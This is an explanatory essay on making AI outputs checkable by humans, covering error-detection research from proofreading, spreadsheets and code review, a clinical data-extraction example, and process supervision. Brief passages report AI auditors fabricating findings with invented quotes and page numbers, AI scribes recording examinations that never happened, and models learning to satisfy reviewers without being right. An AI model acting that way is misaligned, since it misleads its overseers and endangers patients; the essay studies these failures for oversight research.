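# Designing checkable intermediate artifacts so that humans can verify AI outputs

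## What makes an AI output checkable

People who use AI systems for serious work need a way to find their mistakes. Along with its answer, a system can provide material to help people find errors, such as the steps it took, the passages it relied on, a second version made independently, a proof, or a list of assumptions. Researchers in medicine, software engineering and AI safety now study which of these additions help a checker and which only make the answer look better. Part of the groundwork predates AI and comes from experiments on proofreading and data entry.

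An intermediate artifact is anything an AI system produces on the way to or alongside its final output that a person or program can inspect. An artifact is checkable if a given checker finds a high, measured share of its errors with an acceptable amount of time and effort.

### A table of 400 values

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a drug works. An AI reads 20 reports of clinical trials, takes 20 values from each, such as the number of patients, the dose and the deaths in each group, and puts them in a table of 400 values. It then adds a one-page summary. Four of the values are wrong. One sample size has two digits swapped, 212 instead of 221. Another cell gives the deaths in the control group instead of the treated group. A third has a figure from an interim analysis that the final analysis replaced, and the fourth has a percentage in a column of counts. Nobody at the hospital knows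 how many values are wrong or which ones they are.

The example is close to real practice. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had two AI models extract 48 items from each of eight knee-surgery studies, 384 values in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 finished in 27 minutes for $1.97. Both models were fully correct on 82 percent of the values, so the example's assumption of four errors in 400 is optimistic. Such a low error rate also makes the checker's job harder, because she has to stay alert through 396 correct values. *EviStreams* (2026), which describes an extraction system for medical reviews, warns that a single wrong sample size can pass into an estimate pooled across trials and from there into a clinical recommendation.

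The finished table is hard to check because a wrong number looks exactly like a right one, and the same is true of errors in prose. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 clinical notes drafted by three commercial AI scribes, which turn consultations into medical records. They found at least one verified failure in 31 percent of the notes. Two of the three products had recorded physical examinations for consultations that took place by telephone. These passages have the vocabulary and layout of a real examination record, so only a reader who knows the consultation was by telephone has a reason to doubt them.

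If the hospital has only the table, it can check it completely only by redoing the work. Unwillingness to check does not seem to be the main problem. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the US. Seventy percent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those asked about checking said they did it at least some of the time.

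Intermediate artifacts would help the hospital check the table. The AI could give a page number and a quotation for each value and note its assumptions, such as a preference for final analyses over interim ones. A second system could fill in the same table, and a program could list the cells where the two versions differ. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does much of this for a 133-column table of prostate cancer trials. The system provides a page and a quotation for every value, a separate reading of the cited page, and a queue of doubtful cells for a human reviewer. The paper reports 91.7 percent accuracy for the system alone and 95.2 percent after review. The second figure assumes that the reviewer corrects every wrong cell in the queue, so it doesn't show how many of those errors real reviewers would catch.

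### Hits, false alarms and prevalence

Suppose a reviewer checks the hospital's table and marks 23 cells as wrong, of which 3 are wrong and 20 are correct. Her hit rate, the share of real errors that she finds, is 3 out of 4, or 75 percent. Her false alarm rate, the share of correct items that she marks as wrong, is 20 out of 396, or about 5 percent. Prevalence, the share of checked items that contain an error, is 4 out of 400, or 1 percent. When prevalence is this low, even a false alarm rate of 5 percent means that about seven in eight of the cells she marks are correct.

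The prevalence of errors depends on whether cells or rows are counted. If the four errors are in four different trials, 1 percent of the cells are wrong, but 20 percent of the rows contain an error.

Plain accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. A reviewer who approves the whole table unread is right about 99 percent of the cells and has a hit rate of zero. One who rejects every cell has a perfect hit rate, which is why Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, insist on counting false alarms as well as misses. They combine the two rates in a standard index from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a signal from noise:

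d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes −1.64. The imaginary reviewer's d′ is 0.67 + 1.64, or about 2.3. A checker who marks cells at random scores 0. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of planted errors with 10 percent false alarms, a d′ of about 1.1.

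The index distinguishes getting better at seeing errors from becoming more suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI overseers to accept or reject restaurant recommendations with traces (records of the steps that the recommending system claimed to have taken) of varying length attached. Hit rates stayed near 100 percent, but in the most susceptible model, false alarms rose from 58 to 96 percent as the traces grew more detailed, a problem that counting only hits would have missed.

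### Local errors and omissions

A local error is one that a checker can see by looking at one piece of the output and what it cites. The swapped digits are a local error because the cell has 212 and the cited page has 221. The interim figure is also a local error, but only if the citation covers enough of the page to show that the figure is interim.

An output can mislead by omission even when everything it states is correct. Suppose three of the 20 trials recorded serious liver injuries, but the table has no column for them and the summary does not mention them. Every sentence in the summary could be true and every cell could match its source, yet the hospital would still get a false picture of the drug. Comparing the cells with quotations would not reveal the injuries.

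Real extractions contain both errors and omissions. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a model that had to copy 12 rows of results from a cancer trial in one go. Eight rows had at least one error and two were missing. A checker who only compared each row in the output with its source would not notice the missing rows. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study of reviews in health economics, an average of 13 percent of the extracted items were incorrect, 5 percent were incomplete and 8 percent were missing.

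The design of an artifact can change whether an output is checkable. A table cell marked "not reported" normally cites nothing, so a checker has to read the whole trial report to dispute it. Ahuja and colleagues require their system to state which pages it read and what those pages report about the missing item. The checker can start with those pages, though checking only them would miss a value reported elsewhere.

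### Checkable by whom, and in how long

Whether an artifact is checkable depends on who or what is checking it and how much time they have. Suppose each value in a table comes with a page number and a quotation from the source. A program can confirm in milliseconds that the quotation occurs on the page, but the number printed there may not measure what the column is supposed to report. A trial statistician can judge that in a minute. A layperson may not be able to judge it in an hour, and the statistician can't either if she has only ten minutes for the whole table, which is a second and a half per value.

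*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) shows that checkability depends on the checker. AI models and 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems, sometimes with the answering model's justification and sometimes without. Justifications raised the share of correct verdicts from 55 to 85 percent among the AI raters, which answered without any reasoning of their own, but the students' share fell from 84 to 81 percent. The sample is small and these figures measure accuracy rather than hit rates, but they are enough to rule out calling the justifications "checkable" without saying for whom.

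Someone therefore has to measure how well reviewers detect errors. The hospital's four errors are too few for this, because finding three of four is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere between roughly 20 and 99 percent. Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors in work that someone has already verified. They calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without are enough to estimate d′, a measure of how well reviewers distinguish the two, with a standard error of about 0.25. However, this method only tests whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

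Whoever measures errors also has to define beforehand what counts as one. Fox and colleagues had an AI reviewer judge the same candidate errors twice, changing only how strict its instructions were. It upheld 9.3 percent of them under the strict instruction and 79.0 percent under the lenient one.

### Readable and checkable

A readable artifact, one that a person can follow without much effort, is not necessarily checkable, though designers of AI products often seem to assume it is. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations seldom improve joint decisions by people and AI because they seldom let the person verify the answer.

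The experiment closest to the hospital's problem supports them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check tables that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. About 30 percent of the entries were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of why the entry was right or, occasionally, wrong.

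| What the checker saw | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, so they are approximate. People with explanations worked fastest, trusted the extracting AI most and were as confident as the other groups. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the explanation group caught about half as many errors as either of the others. Their d′ was about 1.8, compared with 1.9 for the group given paragraphs and 2.0 for the group given the full article. This suggests that they could tell right from wrong nearly as well and were mostly just more willing to approve. At those rates, a hospital reviewer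 with the full reports would find three of the four errors, and one with explanations would find one or two. Professionals checking trial reports might do better than volunteers reading about wildlife.

Polishing a justification without adding information does not seem to help reviewers detect errors. Zhu and colleagues rewrote justifications as numbered steps, in a more professional register and in simpler language, without changing their content. The changes did not consistently help AI raters judge the answers, and on grade-school mathematics they made the raters less accurate. The rewrites that helped added new information, such as conflicts with other attempts at the same problem. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that readers reported errors less often when the reasoning was worded confidently, while their trust in the system stayed the same.

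Even the outward signs of a good artifact are easy to fake. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model that had to find planted nonsense in a large batch of documents reported items such as a "telepathic squirrel", with page numbers, quoted text and reasons, but none of it was in the documents. A reader could have discovered this at once by searching for the squirrel, but not by judging the report on its form.

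### More work than anyone can read

Checkability matters more because, by 2026, people cannot read everything AI produces. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 100 research papers in 228 hours, and concludes that AI produces research faster than anyone can verify it. One company's coding agents produce more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week, according to a press report cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). The number of people who review such work grows more slowly. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose by 60 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, rose by 32 percent. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses the term "verification debt" for the burden that authors pass on to reviewers when they leave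 AI-assisted work unchecked.

Better models make fewer errors, but their outputs aren't necessarily easier to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that inspectors miss rare errors disproportionately often, so verifying output can take more effort when it is very accurate. The case for intermediate artifacts rests on the hope that judging a specific error can be easier than discovering one, as Nie and Ye (2026) put it in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*.

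### Five views and three questions

There are five main views on what to give the human checker. One is that people should check the work step by step, because a single step is easier to judge than a conclusion. Another is that each claim should appear beside its source, so that the checker can compare the two without having to search. Researchers with a background in data entry would have the work done twice, independently, and ask people to check only the places where the versions differ. Advocates of machine checking want programs to verify the output while people review the specification, which states what must be true for an output to count as correct. Sceptics would not rely on people at all. They cite automation bias, the tendency of people using an imperfect aid, including experts, to miss what it fails to flag and follow its wrong advice.

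These views differ on three questions. The first is whether errors stay inside individual pieces. Checking every step or every source will eventually find errors that do, such as the swapped digits. But when the error lies in what the pieces leave out or how they fit together, as with the liver injuries, a checker can approve all 400 cells and still pass a misleading summary.

Developers train models partly on human approval, so a model may learn to produce steps and citations that satisfy a checker without being right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect this pressure to concentrate the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They are concerned with AI systems that do the research meant to show that the next AI system is safe, where an unnoticed error could lead people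 to release a dangerous system.

Checking effort grows with the size of the output. At a minute per value, one person would need nearly seven hours to check the hospital's table and more than three working years to check a table of 400,000 values.

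## Which errors people catch when they read, and which they miss

Every proposal for helping people check AI outputs depends on which errors they notice when they read. Psychologists have studied this for decades by planting errors in a text, asking people to mark them and counting how many they find. Most of their experiments test spelling errors, which are very different from errors in clinical data. Studies of spreadsheets and computer code are somewhat closer, because an entry there can look normal and still be wrong.

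### Misspelled, wrong and missing words

Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, gave students a 14-page biography of Al Gore with 60 errors. Forty were misspellings with one wrong vowel, such as "systim", ten were words that appeared twice in a row, and ten were missing words. Three groups read the same text with different instructions.

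| Instruction | Misspellings found | Repeated words found | Missing words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read for errors and content | 83% | 48% | 52% |
| Read for errors | 84% | 54% | 57% |
| Read for content, and please circle any errors you notice | 71% | 31% | 34% |

A reader can spot a misspelling by looking at a single word, but has to follow how the sentence fits together to notice a missing word. False alarms were rare, with fewer than three per student over the 14 pages.

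Students who concentrated on errors alone did barely better than those who also read for content. Students who read mainly for content did much worse. The last row overstates how well they did, because it leaves out 14 of the 63 students in that group, who chose not to circle errors. Counting those 14 as finding nothing would lower the hit rate for misspellings to about 55 percent. A manager who reads an AI's summary for its content, and trusts that she will notice mistakes along the way, reads much as this group did.

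Misspellings are harder to catch when they form another real word. In two eye-tracking experiments, proofreaders saw one sentence at a time and said after each whether it contained a spelling error. They caught 89 percent of scrambled non-words, such as "trcak" for "track", and 81 percent of real words in the wrong place, such as "trial" for "trail" in a sentence about runners. They wrongly reported an error in 2 to 4 percent of the correct sentences. These were favourable conditions, since a third of the sentences contained an error and the proofreaders learned after each answer whether they were right. Readers also miss a wrong word more often when it sounds like the right one, as "mail" does for "male" and "mile" does not.

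Readers also catch more misspellings in content words, such as nouns and main verbs, than in function words, such as "the" and "of". This difference remains when experimenters use verbs that can be either type, as "have" is in "I have a car" and "I have eaten". So although function words are more common, familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain it. In a medical summary, an error in a small word can reverse the finding, as when "not" is missing or "than" is in the wrong place.

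Readers in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* underlined mistakes that had arisen naturally in writing, and they also noticed some types more than others. The unevenness therefore doesn't come only from how experimenters plant errors.

AI systems rarely misspell words, so their text contains almost none of the errors that people catch best. A table of numbers, such as the hospital's, has no equivalent of a non-word.

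### Reading what one expects

A fluent reader uses the preceding words to anticipate the next one and moves on once its letters fit her expectation well enough. This makes reading fast, but she sometimes reads the word she expects instead of the one on the page. Common words are especially easy to fill in, so readers miss "grean" for "green" more often than "sleat" for the rarer word "sleet".

Harris and Perfetti tested the effect of expectation by putting the same misspelled word in a predictable context and a surprising one. Some students read about news of "the solar systim" and others about "cosmos systim". To check the contexts, the researchers had ten online workers fill in the blank. At least five had to supply the right word in the predictable version, and no more than one in the surprising version. Students who read for errors and content caught about 80 percent of the misspellings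 in predictable words and 86 percent in surprising ones. Students who read only for errors also caught more of the misspellings in surprising words, so people can't simply switch off their expectations by trying.

Language models write by choosing likely continuations, so it is reasonable but untested to infer that errors in their prose are unusually hard to spot. Predictability made a difference of six percentage points for misspelled words, but none of these students had to find false statements. The kind of error made a far larger difference, with a gap of 31 points between misspellings and missing words in the same group.

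### Familiar text and one's own text

Levy (1983), in *Proofreading familiar text*, found that within a fixed time, people caught more spelling errors in passages they had already read than in new ones. If expectation hides errors, familiarity should have had the opposite effect. Levy and Begin (1984), in a sequel with the same main title, removed a possible flaw in the earlier design and found that people were both faster and more accurate on familiar passages. Their explanation was that understanding a familiar passage takes less effort, which leaves more attention for the letters. They also found that readers weren't just skimming for odd shapes and ignoring the meaning.

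Writers complain that they can't see their own mistakes, and an experiment from the early 1990s partly supported them. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later they proofread either their own essay, another student's essay after seeing an error-free copy, or another student's essay that was new to them, looking for errors such as "student like" for "student life". They found the fewest errors in their own essays and the most in the essays they had previewed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a two-week gap, the result changed. They concluded that the writers' difficulty came from extreme familiarity with the text and had little to do with having written it.

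Later experiments compared different ways of learning a text. Participants first read an error-free passage, then either typed it word for word or wrote an essay using its information. Both groups proofread faster afterwards, but only the typists became more accurate. Accuracy also improved when participants judged whether sentences matched a drawing, a task that requires thinking about meaning but not composing. In another experiment, people who had memorised sentences with highly predictable wording became more likely to overlook errors in them.

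Familiarity therefore seems to help readers catch errors by freeing their attention, but also to make them miss errors by strengthening their expectations. Reading a text once frees attention without teaching the reader the exact words. Someone who has just written or memorised a text knows nearly every word before she reaches it, but after two weeks she has forgotten enough that she has to actually read the words.

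This account reconciles most of the results. When a computer planted errors in function words in students' own passages and in other people's, the results suggested that the planted errors stood out against the students' own writing. In 2022 Burgoyne and colleagues looked again for the own-text handicap in two eye-tracking experiments and found no statistically significant evidence of it. The evidence that a single earlier reading helps is stronger than the evidence that authorship hurts, and the harm of authorship is probably small and dependent on the circumstances.

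Waiting two weeks does not help writers catch every kind of mistake, either. The typical error in these experiments was a slip in the wording, which the writer would recognise on seeing it. But a writer who believes that an interim figure is the final one will probably still believe it two weeks later.

A person who works on a report with an AI system is between an author and a reader. She may have the advantage Levy found after one draft, but may know the text too well after a dozen rounds of revision. Giving the final check to a colleague who has read the report once would be sensible, but that is an extrapolation from spelling errors to factual errors, and from people's own essays to text they asked an AI to write.

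### Errors of meaning

In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) compared how well people catch errors of spelling, grammar and meaning. Twenty-four people aged about 20 and 24 aged about 70 proofread passages of roughly 350 words, each with eight errors of each type. A meaning error might be "moon" for "sun", or a sentence with "smokers" and "nonsmokers" swapped, like the treated and control groups in one cell of the hospital's table. Participants had seven minutes per passage, ample time to read 350 words. They found and corrected 76 percent of the spelling errors, 63 percent of the grammar errors and 39 percent of the meaning errors.

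Attention explains much of this difference. A skilled reader recognises a misspelling almost automatically, but must hold several words or sentences in mind to notice that two groups have been swapped. Shafto cites earlier work in which background noise made people worse at finding errors that depend on context but did not affect how well they found misspellings. In her own experiment, older participants were as good as younger ones at finding spelling errors but worse at finding errors of grammar and meaning.

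She also had participants correct passages in which every error was in bold italics. Their success rate across all three kinds of error rose from 59 to 83 percent. This supports the idea that judging a specific error is easier than discovering one, although participants still failed to correct about one in six marked errors. Her marks were also always accurate, whereas an AI system that highlighted doubtful passages would miss some errors and flag some correct text.

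Shafto's meaning errors clash with the surrounding text or with common knowledge, which gives readers a way to notice them. A wrong sample size usually contradicts nothing else in the text, so 39 percent may overestimate how many such errors careful reading alone can catch.

### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheet errors more closely resemble the hospital's problem. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 students inspect it, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. He took care to keep them from rushing. Working alone, the students found 63 percent of the errors and were overconfident about how well they had done. The groups found 83 percent.

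The groups found no new errors in their meetings. They only pooled what members had already found, and one group dropped an error that a member had caught. If each member had found a random 63 percent of the errors, the chance of all three missing a given error would have been 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5 percent, and the groups would have found about 95 percent. They found far fewer because members tended to miss the same errors. Adding a second or third reader therefore helps less than this calculation suggests.

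The figure of 63 percent has held up fairly well. By 2010, eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants had produced the same average. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts it at 60 percent over nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. By contrast, he reports that people get 95 to 99 percent of simple actions right when they first enter the material, which makes them much better at avoiding errors than at finding them afterwards.

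An average of 60 percent hides large differences between errors. In 2004 Warren Anderson had 65 people, with nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience on average, inspect a spreadsheet with 15 planted errors. They found 37 percent. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, reproduce his results for each error, including these:

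| Planted error | Inspectors who found it |
|---|---|
| A formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| A formula contains the number 25 instead of a reference to cell C25 | 55% |
| A formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| A typing error in the data | 32% |
| A number stored as text | 15% |
| A year-2000 date problem | 2% |

Two thirds of these experienced users missed the typing error in the data, which is the closest match to the hospital's swapped digits. The result for the missing variable is more surprising, because Panko warns in his 2016 review that people are very bad at detecting omissions. The likely explanation is that a formula with a missing variable looks incomplete to someone who knows what it should calculate, just as a sentence with a missing word does. The three trials with liver injuries leave no such gap in the hospital's table. An inspector would have to think of liver injuries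 herself, and neither Anderson's experiment nor the one on missing words measured how often people do that.

Planted errors may also be unlike real ones. Aurigemma and Panko note that people tend to plant simple errors, and that in software engineering, planting errors has given good estimates of how many easy errors remain but poor estimates of how many hard ones do. They therefore used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that students had made while working from a written description of a company. Each inspector received one spreadsheet without knowing whether it contained errors. Together, the inspectors found 56 percent of the errors, not far below the rate for planted ones. Error-flagging software did far worse on these errors than it had on planted ones in earlier studies.

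The inspectors found 69 percent of the execution errors, in which the author had the right idea but entered it wrongly, and only 48 percent of the planning errors, in which the idea was wrong. Planning errors were about five times as common as execution errors. The swapped digits in the hospital's table are an execution error. The interim figure is closer to a planning error, because the AI chose the wrong analysis and then copied the figure from it correctly.

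Experience seems to help less than one would hope. Panko cites a 1993 experiment in which experienced spreadsheet users inspected faster than others but found no more errors. The hospital's statistician may have an advantage over these users because she knows what the numbers mean. Aurigemma and Panko think this knowledge is important for finding planning errors.

### Code, and the speed of reading

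Software engineers have inspected each other's code by reading it since the 1970s, when Michael Fagan set out a formal method. Its main rules, according to Aurigemma and Panko, are that a team of people who already know the code and its purpose reads about 100 statements per session, and spends no more than about two hours preparing and about two hours meeting. One round usually finds 60 to 80 percent of the errors.

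Aurigemma and Panko report that a single inspector finds 40 to 60 percent of defects, while Panko's 2016 review gives 20 to 40 percent. The underlying studies used different programs and defects, so different estimates are not surprising. Both ranges are below the spreadsheet average. Companies inspect in teams and in several rounds because one inspector misses so many defects.

According to Aurigemma and Panko, people can inspect only 100 to 200 lines of code an hour before the share of errors they find falls rapidly. In practice, inspectors often read faster. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies (2013)* reports a rate of about 630 lines an hour, in line with experience in industry. That count includes blank lines and comments, and the inspectors used checklists that focused on particular parts of the code, so they did not read every line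 with equal care.

Reviewers' attention also declines within a single review. Most code review tools list the changed files in alphabetical order, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change to five files. They put one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for roughly half of the reviewers.

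One defect gave no discount to customers at membership level 2, although the comment directly above the code specified 10 percent. When the file with this defect came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61 percent) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) when it came last. The other defect was a missing command that let the program continue into the wrong calculation. For that one, the difference was smaller and could have been chance. Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Around three quarters of them said afterwards that the position of the defects had not affected them.

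Half of all the reviewers missed the discount defect, even though it was a local error, with the rule and the code that broke it only a few lines apart. Putting an item close to the information that would reveal an error in it isn't enough if the reader doesn't compare the two.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews? (2021)* compares 516 code reviews for Google's Chromium OS that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the change was spread over more directories, and more likely to when the review took longer. Developers who had done more reviews were, if anything, less successful, and the paper recommends sharing out reviews more evenly to prevent fatigue. These are correlations, and the busiest reviewers may have received the hardest code.

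### Cutting AI text into pieces

The work on code gives some support to checking AI output in short batches. The hospital could divide its 400 values into sessions and give each reviewer the trials in a different order, so that the same trial does not always come last. Any batch size would be a guess, because the limit of 100 to 200 lines an hour comes from reviewing programs, and a line of code is not equivalent to a table cell or a sentence in a summary.

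Where an artifact is divided matters as much as how small the pieces are. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers with more working memory were better at finding defects that involve several distant parts of a program, but working memory made little difference for other defects. A good division would keep together the parts a reviewer has to compare, so that she relies less on memory.

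The hospital's four errors call for different ways of dividing the table for review. The cell that gives the control group's deaths instead of the treated group's repeats the number next to it, which looks suspicious only if the reviewer sees both groups side by side. The percentage in a column of counts may stand out when she reads down the column, but probably not when she reads across the row. The swapped digits and the interim figure look normal in any arrangement, so she can find them only by going back to the trial reports. Dividing the table into smaller pieces would not reveal the missing liver injuries.

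Breaking up fluent prose might also help by keeping readers from moving past errors too easily. For example, a reviewer could check the claims in the summary as a shuffled list. Harris and Perfetti's results suggest that this would help readers catch slightly more misspellings, but whether it exposes false claims is untested. Shuffling would also remove the context that readers need to notice errors of meaning.

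The laboratory hit rates are probably too high for the hospital's table, since Panko's students had eight errors to find in one spreadsheet and people miss more errors when errors are rare. Even at 63 percent per error, a single reviewer would catch all four of the hospital's errors only about one time in six. Three reviewers who pooled their findings and matched Panko's group rate of 83 percent would catch all four a little less than half the time. Both estimates assume that the hospital's errors are equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another.

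## The case for checking work step by step

Supporters of step-by-step checking want people to judge how an AI system did its work as well as what it produced. They argue that a single step usually takes little background to judge, while judging a conclusion can mean keeping the whole task in mind. They also argue that catching a mistake early keeps it from spoiling later work.

### Supervising the process

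Developers often train AI systems on outcomes, scoring the final result and adjusting the system until the scores go up. In *The spectrum* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, described a range between this approach and supervising the process, and argued for supervising the process. They pointed out that people already trust a lot of work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. Archaeologists can't look up the true age of a stone tool, but they can date the layer of sediment where it lay.

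Stuhlmüller and Byun's main example is close to the hospital's problem. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help her could first define the question and search for papers. She would then check whether each study addresses her question, whether it is a randomised trial and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. Finally, she would drop the studies that fail and combine the rest. Another person can check whether a trial was randomised without knowing anything else about the review. Stuhlmüller and Byun call such pieces "independently meaningful" and regard breaking long tasks into them as the fundamental problem for their approach.

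Dividing a system into parts is not enough to make it checkable. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go and chess, has three parts, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But its developers trained all three together to win games, so none has to represent the game in a form a person could inspect.

Process supervision can work where nobody can observe the outcome in time, as with a forecast of a policy's effects over several decades. It also gives a system less opportunity to score well on an outcome measure without doing the task well. However, Stuhlmüller and Byun expected developers to feel strong pressure to train on outcomes instead. Training a whole system on its final score nearly always raises that score, but it also makes the parts lose the separate meanings that made them checkable.

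A year later, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) gave the idea experimental support. OpenAI trained two reward models, which score another model's work, one using feedback on final answers and the other using feedback on every step. For each problem in a mathematics test, a language model wrote many solutions and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on steps more often picked a solution with the correct final answer, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. OpenAI also argued that rewarding steps trains a model to reason in ways people endorse, but cautioned that nobody knew whether the results would extend beyond mathematics.

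The idea has since developed into a family of training methods. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces it mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and notes that since January 2025 it has also been called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under MONA, an overseer rewards each action based on the consequences she expects, and the actual outcome doesn't affect the reward.

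OpenAI's experiment showed that feedback on steps can produce a better automatic judge. It did not test whether people find more errors in finished work when they are given the steps, which is what the hospital needs to know.

### Finding the faulty step in arithmetic

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested how the presentation of steps affects human checkers. They gave each of 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to grade-school problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom floor from the number and size of its tiles. The students had to decide whether each solution was right and, if not, name the faulty step.

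One group read the steps as ordinary text. Another saw them as a graph, with quantities in boxes and lines showing which calculation led to which result. A third saw highlighted text, one step at a time, and a fourth saw lines resembling computer code.

| Format | Right about the solution | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 |
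| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 |

The gains in accuracy over plain text were statistically significant, but the differences in speed were not.

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who marked all ten wrong without reading them would have scored 90 percent, more than any group achieved. The graph may therefore have raised scores partly by making students more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct solution, so each group's false alarm rate rests on about 31 judgements, too few for a precise estimate.

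Students with the graph were 19 percentage points better at naming the faulty step, and suspicion alone can't explain that lead. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student guessing at random would name the right one at most a quarter of the time. The lead is good evidence that the graph helped students find errors.

However, the students with plain text also saw every step, so the experiment compared ways of laying out steps and did not test whether steps are better than a bare answer. The graph came with other aids, including a summary of the problem and a consistent colour for each quantity. The highlighted text and code-like lines had similar aids, and students who used them did not score significantly differently from those who used the graph, so the graph layout itself may have contributed little.

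The figures probably wouldn't apply to the hospital's table, because 90 percent of the solutions in the study were wrong, while only 1 percent of the table's values are. The researchers also used errors in known, labelled steps. The nine types of error included wrong calculations, wrong units and missing steps, and no format had a significant advantage on any of them.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) found a similar benefit with records of real work by coding agents, AI systems that write and run software over many steps. Twenty people answered questions about ten such records, seeing half as a text log and half as a graph. They answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the graph, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76 percent with the log, taking 100 seconds per question.

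The questions covered what the agent had done, where it had failed and why, but not whether its final result was right. The graph also marked failed actions in red, such as commands the computer had rejected. That helps when the software registers a failure, but copying 212 instead of 221 into a table would count as a successful action and wouldn't turn red.

### When to stop and check

Checking after every step takes a lot of time, but checking only at the end can waste all the work the agent did after its first mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out how to balance the time spent checking against the work wasted.

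They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem. They then corrected the agent and waited while it redid the work from the faulty step onwards. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end.

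The model uses this pattern to choose checkpoints, where the agent stops and asks a person to confirm the work so far. Suppose a person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. She spends some time checking the work at that point. If it is correct, only the time after step j remains. If it is wrong, she finds the first faulty step, m, explains the correction and waits for the agent to redo steps m to j. The redone steps could be wrong too, so the confirmed work now ends at step m − 1.

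If every step takes the same time to diagnose and redo, the expected time is:

T(i, j) = c + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ Q(i, m) · [(m − i) · d + f + (j − m + 1) · r + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every possible first faulty step m, from i + 1 to j. The other symbols are:

- c is the time to confirm a state, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, f the time to explain a correction and r the time to redo one step.
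- P(i, j) is the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct.
- Q(i, m) is the probability that step m is the first faulty one.
- V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible next checkpoints j, or in other words the expected time left under the best plan. After the person confirms the last step, it is zero.

The formula leaves out the first run of each step, which takes the same time under any plan. A computer solves it by working backwards from the last step.

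### A five-step example

Suppose an agent does a five-step task and gets the steps right with probabilities of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent. Confirming a state, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. This example leaves out the time to explain a correction, because every error needs correcting no matter when the person finds it.

If the person has confirmed four steps, only the check after step 5 remains. It takes one unit. There is a 15 percent chance that step 5 is wrong, in which case she needs one unit to inspect it, one for the agent to redo it and then another check:

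V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))

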